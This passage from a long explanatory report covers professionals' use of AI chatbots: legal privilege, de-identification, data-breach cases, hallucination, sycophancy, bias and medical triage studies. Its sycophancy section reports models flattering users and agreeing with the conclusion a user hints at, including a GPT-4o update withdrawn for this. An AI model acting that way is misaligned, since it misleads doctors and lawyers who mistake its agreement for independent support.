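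Rakoff found no privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. On confidentiality, he relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected their prompts, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He also cited the January 2026 order about the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they choose to give OpenAI. Whether Heppner had sought legal advice was a closer question, but his lawyers had not directed him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

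A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't protect Heppner's documents either, because his lawyers had neither asked for them nor put their strategy into them. Another judge in the same district had earlier held that the doctrine can cover material a party prepares without a lawyer's direction, and Rakoff said he disagreed.

According to a footnote in the ruling, even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as with any other third party. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot to ask what it means could lose protection for the advice in it.

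The ruling is narrower than many warnings about it suggest. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the ruling left open whether a lawyer's own use of AI would be protected, whether a private tool or a different privacy policy would change the result, and what happens when a client uses a chatbot at a lawyer's direction. Rakoff suggested that in this last case Claude might count as something like the lawyer's agent.

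A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same year in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes the decision as protecting work product made with AI. The person using ChatGPT in that case had no lawyer, so the question of whether a lawyer had directed the work did not arise. Work product protection is also harder to lose than privilege. Showing a document to almost any outsider can destroy privilege, but work product protection usually survives unless the disclosure makes the opponent likely to see the document. The two decisions are therefore compatible, and neither binds courts elsewhere.

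They reflect a disagreement about what a chatbot is. If it resembles a word processor, typing into it reveals nothing to anyone. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on the ground that a chatbot is something a person converses with. Rakoff thought the comparison with software didn't help Heppner anyway, since using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the point about confidentiality, because lawyers routinely store privileged documents with cloud companies that can also disclose data to the authorities.

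### When removing the name is not enough

Professionals often say they take out the names first. Under HIPAA, a hospital can freely share a record that it has de-identified by one of two methods.

The "Safe Harbor" method requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs, places smaller than a state (apart from the first three digits of most postcodes), every part of a date except the year, and ages above 89. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the patient. Under the other method, "Expert Determination", someone with suitable statistical training analyses the data, concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

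An invented note describes a "Woman, 34, from a named town, admitted on 3 March 2026 with a rare metabolic disease." In this example, the town has 12,000 people, its state has 6 million, and the disease affects one person in 100,000. About one person in 150 is a woman of any given age. The table gives the expected number of people who fit each version of the note.

| What the note reveals | Expected matches |
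|---|---|
| Woman of 34 in the town | 80 |
| Woman of 34 in the town with the disease | 0.0008 |
| Woman of 34 in the state with the disease | 0.4 |
| Woman in her thirties in the state with the disease | 4 |
| Woman in her thirties in the state with "a metabolic disorder" that affects one in 1,000 | 400 |

Her age, sex and town match 80 people, but adding the diagnosis makes it almost certain that she is the only one who fits. The date helps anyone who knows her identify her without a register of patients. For example, a neighbour who saw the ambulance on 3 March could recognise her and learn the diagnosis from the note.

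Safe Harbor removes the town and shortens the date to "2026", but it leaves the age and the disease. With 0.4 other matches expected in the whole state, there is about a two-in-three chance that she is the only one. A doctor who realises this can no longer rely on the checklist. An expert might widen the age to a decade and make the diagnosis less specific, which raises the expected number of other matches to 400, but a doctor who wanted advice about that particular disease would then get a useless answer. Redaction software has the same problem, because it can delete names and numbers more easily than it can detect that a set of ordinary facts is unique.

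Under the GDPR, data is personal if anyone could identify the person by means that they are reasonably likely to use, and there is no checklist for deciding this. If a hospital replaces the name in a note with a code and keeps the key, the note is still personal data for the hospital. Some of the German trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues had used AI to analyse anonymised pictures of skin conditions. A close-up of a rash may well be anonymous, but a tattoo in the picture or a detailed history typed beside it could identify the patient.

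### Documented cases

The most detailed public account of such a case is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) in Australia. It concerns a report that the worker drafted for the Children's Court. The court was deciding whether a young child needed protection after police charged the parents with sexual offences that did not involve the child.

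The worker's manager approved the report. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment and suspected the worker had used ChatGPT. Parts of the report used American spelling, and some sentences made no sense. The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, then listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care.

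The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this because its logs recorded visits to the website but not what anyone typed there. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other details. Colleagues had seen the worker type in clients' names when demonstrating the tool, and names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written. Someone using ChatGPT to save time also seemed unlikely to remove every name and then put them all back.

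The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. The errors did not change the outcome for the child. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The department had online privacy training and a general policy on acceptable use of technology, but no rules or training on chatbots. OVIC ordered the department to stop child-protection staff from using chatbots.

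Under Victorian law, text that ChatGPT generates about an identifiable person counts as a new collection of personal information. The worker therefore collected inaccurate information about the family and passed it to the court. This part of the finding did not depend on what the worker typed or whether OpenAI received a name.

The department's own review of the worker's unit found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 cases over one year. In the second half of 2023, nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13%, visited the ChatGPT website. Neither figure is a count of breaches, because writing style is weak evidence of ChatGPT use and a visit to the website doesn't mean that someone pasted in a client's file.

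A temporary worker at a government agency in neighbouring New South Wales put far more people's data into ChatGPT. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the worker uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows between 12 and 15 March 2025. It held information, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, about 2,031 people in a programme for owners of flood-prone homes. The agency has not said publicly how it discovered the upload. It disclosed the breach in October, when iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported an early estimate of up to 3,000 people affected.

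Under the state's scheme, the agency investigates its own breach. In the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025), Privacy Commissioner Sonia Minutillo said that the agency had notified her and that staff must never enter such information into public platforms. An independent review called for better governance, training and data security, and the agency has since limited manual downloads from some systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. The agency says there is no evidence that a third party has accessed the data, presumably meaning a third party other than OpenAI, which received the whole spreadsheet.

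The Dutch privacy regulator learned of its cases because employers reported them. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) describes a family doctor's assistant who entered patients' private information into a ChatGPT-based program. The law firm Alston & Bird says the assistant did this against the practice's instructions. It also mentions a telecom employee who entered a file of customers' addresses. The regulator responded by publicly warning all organisations.

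Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026) counts 39,407 breaches reported in 2025, of which 25,189 involved letters. It has no separate category for chatbots, so its figures can't show whether breaches involving them have become more common. Its chapter on AI covers criminals' use of AI for phishing.

In a July 2026 notice, the Californian hospital group Loma Linda University Health (2026) said that someone had accidentally uploaded a research file to an outside AI platform on 25 May. An ethics board had approved the study. The file may have included medical record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. The notice does not mention names, but a file with record numbers or full dates of birth would still fail Safe Harbor, because both are on its list of identifiers. The group asked the platform to delete the file and began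 reviewing its own policies and training. The notice does not say how the group found the upload or mention any action by a regulator.

Staff data is at risk too. In November 2025, an employee at Hawaii State Hospital entered a colleague's name, address, birth date and social security number into ChatGPT, then sent the result to another employee in an unencrypted email. The Hawaii Department of Health submitted its *Report of Security Breach by the Hawaii State Hospital, Department of Health* to the state legislature under Hawaii's breach law. HIPAA probably did not apply, because it excludes records a hospital keeps as an employer.

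These cases are almost certainly a small part of the total. An employer usually can't see what staff type into a personal account, and the Victorian case came to light only because ChatGPT wrote something so inappropriate that a lawyer noticed.

### What a proper contract changes

Employers have a good reply to much of this. If a hospital buys an organisation account, signs a business associate agreement or a GDPR processor contract, and keeps staff within its terms, the doctor can lawfully paste in the discharge letter. The provider then works for the hospital, much as a transcription company does. Hospitals already trust outside companies with whole databases of records, so it would be strange to treat one letter in a chatbot as uniquely dangerous. If a hospital refuses to provide such an account, its staff may have no lawful way to use a chatbot with patient data. Most of the German trainees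 had no paid AI subscription, and seven worked in practices with no AI built into their systems.

The contract has to be with the right party and cover the product being used. In a hospital, the duty to have a business associate agreement falls on the hospital, so the optional agreement that an employed doctor can accept individually for ChatGPT for Clinicians probably doesn't meet it. A doctor who switches from an approved app to a browser feature that the agreement excludes no longer has a contract covering the patient data entered there.

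Having a contract doesn't justify uploading more of a record than the task needs, either. The New South Wales worker could lawfully have put data in an approved account, but may still have had no reason to upload more than 12,000 rows. Courts also haven't settled whether using an organisation's account preserves legal privilege. The confidentiality part of *Heppner* rests on a consumer privacy policy, so a law firm whose contract forbids training and disclosure should be in a stronger position. However, the part about Claude not being a lawyer would still apply to a client who consults it alone.

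The Victorian case also involved a duty of accuracy, which no data contract can satisfy. With an organisation account, the worker might have avoided an unauthorised disclosure to OpenAI, but the court would still have received a false description of a child's safety. OVIC ordered the department to stop child-protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot as well, even though employers buy that product under contract.

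## Why chatbots give false answers

ChatGPT wrote the passage about the doll in the Victorian child-protection report by the same process it uses to write correct sentences. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. The program is working normally when it produces one, although the word suggests a malfunction.

### Fluency and facts

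When a chatbot has written "She was born on", its model gives a high probability to words that begin a date, because biographies in its training text continue that way. If that text never gave this person's birthday, the model spreads the probability over many dates. The software picks one, and the sentence reads the same whether the date is right or wrong.

Models learn grammar, tone and medical vocabulary thoroughly because these follow patterns that recur in millions of documents. A particular fact may appear in one document or in none. Fluent writing is therefore a poor sign that a chatbot's answer is true, although a human colleague who writes fluently about a subject often knows it.

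In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

The paper's four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that a model would make such errors even if its training text contained no mistakes.

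Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if someone checks whether the probability it gives a statement is above a set threshold. Where the sorting goes wrong, the model will also write false statements. For a model that has completed only its initial training on general text, the relationship is:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

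A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is tiny. Initial training also pushes miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often things actually occur, towards zero. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. With both quantities small, the model's rate of false answers depends largely on how often it fails to sort true statements from false ones. Nobody can sort true birthdays from false ones without having seen them, so the model gets many of them wrong.

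The theory also gives a rough estimate of how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model at this stage should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing from the text altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text mentions them so often. For the same reason, models are presumably more reliable on the usual dose of a common drug than on a detail from a single case report.

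Some errors have other causes. The titles of journal articles usually appear in many places, including authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists, yet chatbots often invent references. In the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

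"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

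Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
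|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. Judged only by correct answers, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost three, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer model −56. Both would do worse than a program that always said "I don't know", which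 would score zero.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines to respond if the two answers disagree. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers also stated a penalty of three or nine points in the question itself. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four still answered too often and scored below zero.

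These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from those tests, because developers also use other measures and train their models in unpublished ways. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, but acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state one. A doctor asking about a dose would probably want the chatbot to decline unless it was almost certain, while someone looking for ideas for a talk might welcome guesses.

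It may also be hard to train models to follow such instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method failed to make models behave differently at different confidence thresholds, and that the new method it proposes succeeds.

### False details in the question

A chatbot can also give a false answer because the user's question contains a mistake. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a patient with a raised level of a blood protein that doesn't exist. The model continues a text that includes the question, and in most medical text that mentions a test result, an interpretation follows. The model is therefore more likely to produce an explanation of the result than a statement that the protein doesn't exist.

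In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in clinical cases, and the language models frequently elaborated on them. Better instructions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Making the models' choice of words less random gave no significant improvement.

The researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how often chatbots make mistakes in ordinary use. But clinical notes contain errors too, and a patient may misremember a drug's name. Larger models tend to accept fewer false medical claims, with some exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

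### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. Unlike accepting a false detail, it can happen when the user has stated every fact correctly and only hinted at a conclusion. A user who asks "I think this is just a virus, don't you?" may get a different answer from one who asks "What could this be?", even when the symptoms are the same.

Chatbots give false answers partly because of how developers train them. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to like answers that agree with them and may not notice when a pleasant answer is wrong, so the training can reward agreement as well as accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.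 The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

A doctor or lawyer who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can easily reveal in the question which diagnosis or argument they already favour, and then mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent support.

### Missing context

A clinician who hears "Is it safe to fast for two days?" will usually ask about diabetes, medication and past illness before answering. A chatbot can ask too, but often answers straight away. Tests that mark answers as right or wrong may contribute to this, since they give no credit for asking the user to clarify.

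Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined how much the missing information matters in real conversations in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each answer twice, once on its own and once with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

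When raters had the user's profile, the share of conversations they rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe was unsafe for the person who asked. Fitness advice changed the most, going from among the safest kinds to among the riskiest once the rater had the user's medical history. Heavy lifting, for example, is fine for most healthy adults but can be dangerous after surgery.

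A language model gave these ratings, so they reflect its judgment of risk rather than actual injuries. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online work platform. ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered, so the comparison shows how much the missing information mattered, not that ChatGPT failed to use it.

Giving the chatbot more information is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI's connected medical records may help with this, but it makes de-identification harder.

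### Different answers to the same question

A model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The software usually picks each word at random from the likely options, and one different choice early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can reduce this randomness, but models still sometimes give different answers to the same question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model the questions repeatedly.

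The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. They were able to do the tasks, since each model could solve every group when allowed several attempts. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

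Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one leading model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It also contains no clinical cases.

Medical chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. For *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) put a medical exam question five times to each of a sample of 1,500 customised medical chatbots in OpenAI's online store. About 60% gave moderately stable answers, and the rest varied more. Because the study used only one exam case, it can't show how these chatbots would behave across medicine.

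Inconsistency matters most when a decision is close. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical AI program received the same prompt twice. Its decision changed in 2.2% of pairs about moving a patient to intensive care, but in 17.9% of pairs about caution with controlled drugs. A doctor who asks only once won't see this variation. Asking again in a new conversation is an easy way to check for it, although a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

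### The patient's sex, race, income and wording

Models learn from text about a healthcare system that treats some patients worse than others. Young and Matthews cite an American emergency department study in which 45% of women received an opioid for pain, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. A model could learn such a pattern and repeat it.

Researchers usually test for this by changing only the description of the patient. If the patient is "a wealthy man" in one version of a case and "a homeless man" in another, any difference in the advice must come from the label or from random variation. Some differences are justified, because sex affects the likelihood of many diseases and a homeless patient may need a different discharge plan.

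In the largest test of this kind, Mahmud Omar and other researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and advised no further tests more often for those with low incomes.

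The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The largest reported difference was in mental health assessments, which the models recommended about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences. Unnecessary procedures carry risks, and an unwanted psychiatric referral can be insulting.

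Telling a model to avoid bias helps only partly. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that such instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases with GPT-4o.

In November 2026, Young and Matthews reached a different result for pain. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 cases. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, covering four races and both sexes, which the researchers either stated or suggested with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about 69 would look significant by chance. The pain ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

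The result is less certain for opioids, because part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

The two studies are compatible. Young and Matthews tested only pain treatment and did not vary income, housing or sexuality, which produced some of the clearest effects at Mount Sinai. They had found larger effects in emergency triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), five models changed their decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs when the researchers swapped the patient's sex. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, because other models in separate tests changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions when the prompt stayed the same. The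 bias was strongest against older women. The researchers warn that they measured disagreement rather than harm to patients.

Other tests have also given mixed results. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that answers from one of them, Qwen, suggested that women need less pain medication. Young and Matthews included Qwen models in their test and found no such effect. Versions, languages and tasks differ, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one model applies to the one it has bought.

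The wording of a case can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't mention a group, so removing race from a prompt would not remove cues such as stigmatising language or dialect. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage study in which a single sentence of stigmatising language moved models towards less aggressive treatment, and adding more strengthened the effect. Research outside medicine has found that models make racist decisions based on a person's dialect alone. A patient who types in dialect might therefore get different advice from one who uses standard English, but the pain study did not test this.

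### Search, sources and longer reasoning

Searching the web, or retrieving documents from a chosen collection, helps most with rare facts, because the model can copy a date or a dose from a page instead of reproducing it from training. By September 2025, OpenAI reported that some models came close to 100% on simple factual tests such as SimpleQA. But search only helps when the chatbot uses it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The chatbots either did not search or could not, and gave three different wrong answers.

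A model's confidence can be unreliable even when it answers from retrieved documents. In *CalibraRL* (2026), a model using retrieved documents gave many wrong answers with more than 80% confidence, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average. Sources can also be wrong or out of date, and a web search won't find an allergy that a patient forgot to mention.

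Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with tasks they can break into parts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" across ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, longer reasoning improved answers about images far less than answers about text, and 73% of the remaining errors were visual. This limitation may also matter when someone shows a chatbot a photograph of a rash, although the test did not include medical images.

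Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of health advice in the donated conversations that was rated high-risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the newer models harder or more personal questions, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse.

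## How often medical answers are wrong or unsafe

The best-known figure for unsafe chatbot advice comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February. In the test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. According to the study's supplementary tables, the researchers ran the test from 9 to 11 January, within days of the product's launch, and their log recorded that the product was using a version of GPT-5-mini.

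The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each as two vignettes, or short written patient cases. One vignette gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They entered each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. That produced 960 responses. (The paper's "16 conditions" are these variations, not diseases.) Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

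- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get a medical assessment in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

Three physicians set the correct answers. They accepted either of two neighbouring letters for 30 of the vignettes and only one letter for the other 30.

Only four of those 30 vignettes were emergencies, and they described two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each of the four had 16 variations, which gave 64 responses. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 concerned the asthma patient.

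This patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The fuller version also included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, a sign that the patient was no longer breathing well enough. ChatGPT Health identified the sign but rated the case as less urgent because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five misses on ketoacidosis came from the version with laboratory results. Given only symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time.

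After the first round of peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. The rate of under-triage therefore depends heavily on which responses are counted.

| Responses counted | Under-triaged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two emergencies in the main test | 33 of 64 | 52% |
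| All six emergencies, including the four textbook ones | 33 of 192 | 17% |
| All vignettes in the main test with one correct answer | 43 of 480 | 9% |
| The whole main test | 46 of 960 | 5% |

None of these figures is the share of real emergencies that the product misses, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. In the journal's peer review file, one reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and argued that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests because the variations rarely changed the answer. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentioned the good results on textbook emergencies. It also said that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care, but did not explain that there were four such cases.

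ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. Most of these errors occurred when it was given only the patient's symptoms.

The study's findings on suicide have received less attention but may be more serious. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a US crisis line's number. A 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills got the banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal blood results. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Normal blood results don't show whether someone is suicidal, so a patient could not predict when the safeguard would work.

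### The dispute over the forced letter

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse Today reported. The study's prompts were unusual in that they told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these instructions mattered. They first ran their own asthma case 25 times in each format on five models. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two models, both Claude, were right every time in both formats.

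An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The researchers withdrew that general claim after a larger experiment that tested six models on the original 60 vignettes in four formats. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the facts and urgency of the originals. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

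| Patient's message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers did not improve results overall, and they scored much worse on the four emergency vignettes. But every free-text "miss" was a C, and many of these answers were more careful than that letter suggests. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. No letter on the scale covers this kind of conditional advice. Three-fifths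 of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and a single-message test doesn't allow for that follow-up.

The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. They also collected new answers for each format, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice, not just in how it was scored.

The 52% figure for missed emergencies rests on two patients, and the critics have shown that it is not a general rate. A similar test can produce rates from 17% to 50% with the same six models. Given the original instructions, these models also recommended the emergency department for both versions of the ketoacidosis patient every time. ChatGPT Health's five misses on that patient may therefore be due to the product itself, or to the variations that Fraile Navarro and colleagues left out.

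The asthma result is harder to dismiss. When the patient gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health chose C ("within 24 to 48 hours") in 15 of 16 responses, and the six other models rarely chose the emergency department in any format. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, but the physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice. The two sides disagree about medicine as well as test design. Even so, C is worrying advice for someone whose inhaler has stopped working, and much worse than the "within hours" that the other models gave in free text. The critics did not examine the crisis banner, so they have not challenged that finding.

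### Other tests of urgency

Results on the same test differ between products. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that draws on medical journals. It under-triaged the patient in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, and in none when it had objective findings such as laboratory results. It over-triaged patients who could stay at home about as often as ChatGPT Health did. In 65 cases it declined to choose a level, always for a less urgent patient who had given only symptoms. Declining might be sensible when the user is a doctor who can get the missing information, but less useful to a patient at home.

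A 2026 test of newer chatbots on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, collected 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 gave the correct or an acceptable level of urgency in 88.7% of them, compared with 82.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. In the 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT-5.5 gave too low a level of urgency in four (8%), Gemini in eight (16%) and Grok in eleven (22%). These rates are much lower than 52%, but even 8% is high for patients who may be struggling to breathe.

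Some of the most favourable results come from psychiatry. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 112 vignettes covering conditions such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), but in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when clinicians' ratings were used as the standard. When the chatbots missed an emergency, they often identified that the person was deteriorating but gave too much weight to the absence of a suicide plan or current violence. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases.

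The chatbots were much worse at recognising cases that could wait. Of their 786 errors, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. They correctly identified only 19.6% of the patients who needed an assessment within a week, less than the 25% that random guessing would achieve. Unlike the result in the asthma case, the general pattern did not depend on making the chatbots answer with a letter. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead, the chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies.

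A language model wrote the patient messages in this study, and they were unusually thorough. They had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed for the decision, whereas a person in crisis may write one line. The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the consumer products. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

### Real conversations

People's actual questions are messier, and most are not about emergencies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 15,555 health conversations from paid volunteers' ChatGPT histories and had Gemini rate each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. They gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and counted 3 or below as high-risk. By this measure, 21.5% of conversations were high-risk in India, 22.3% in Brazil, 20.6% in Nigeria and 26.3% in Pakistan. The most common score in every country was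 7.

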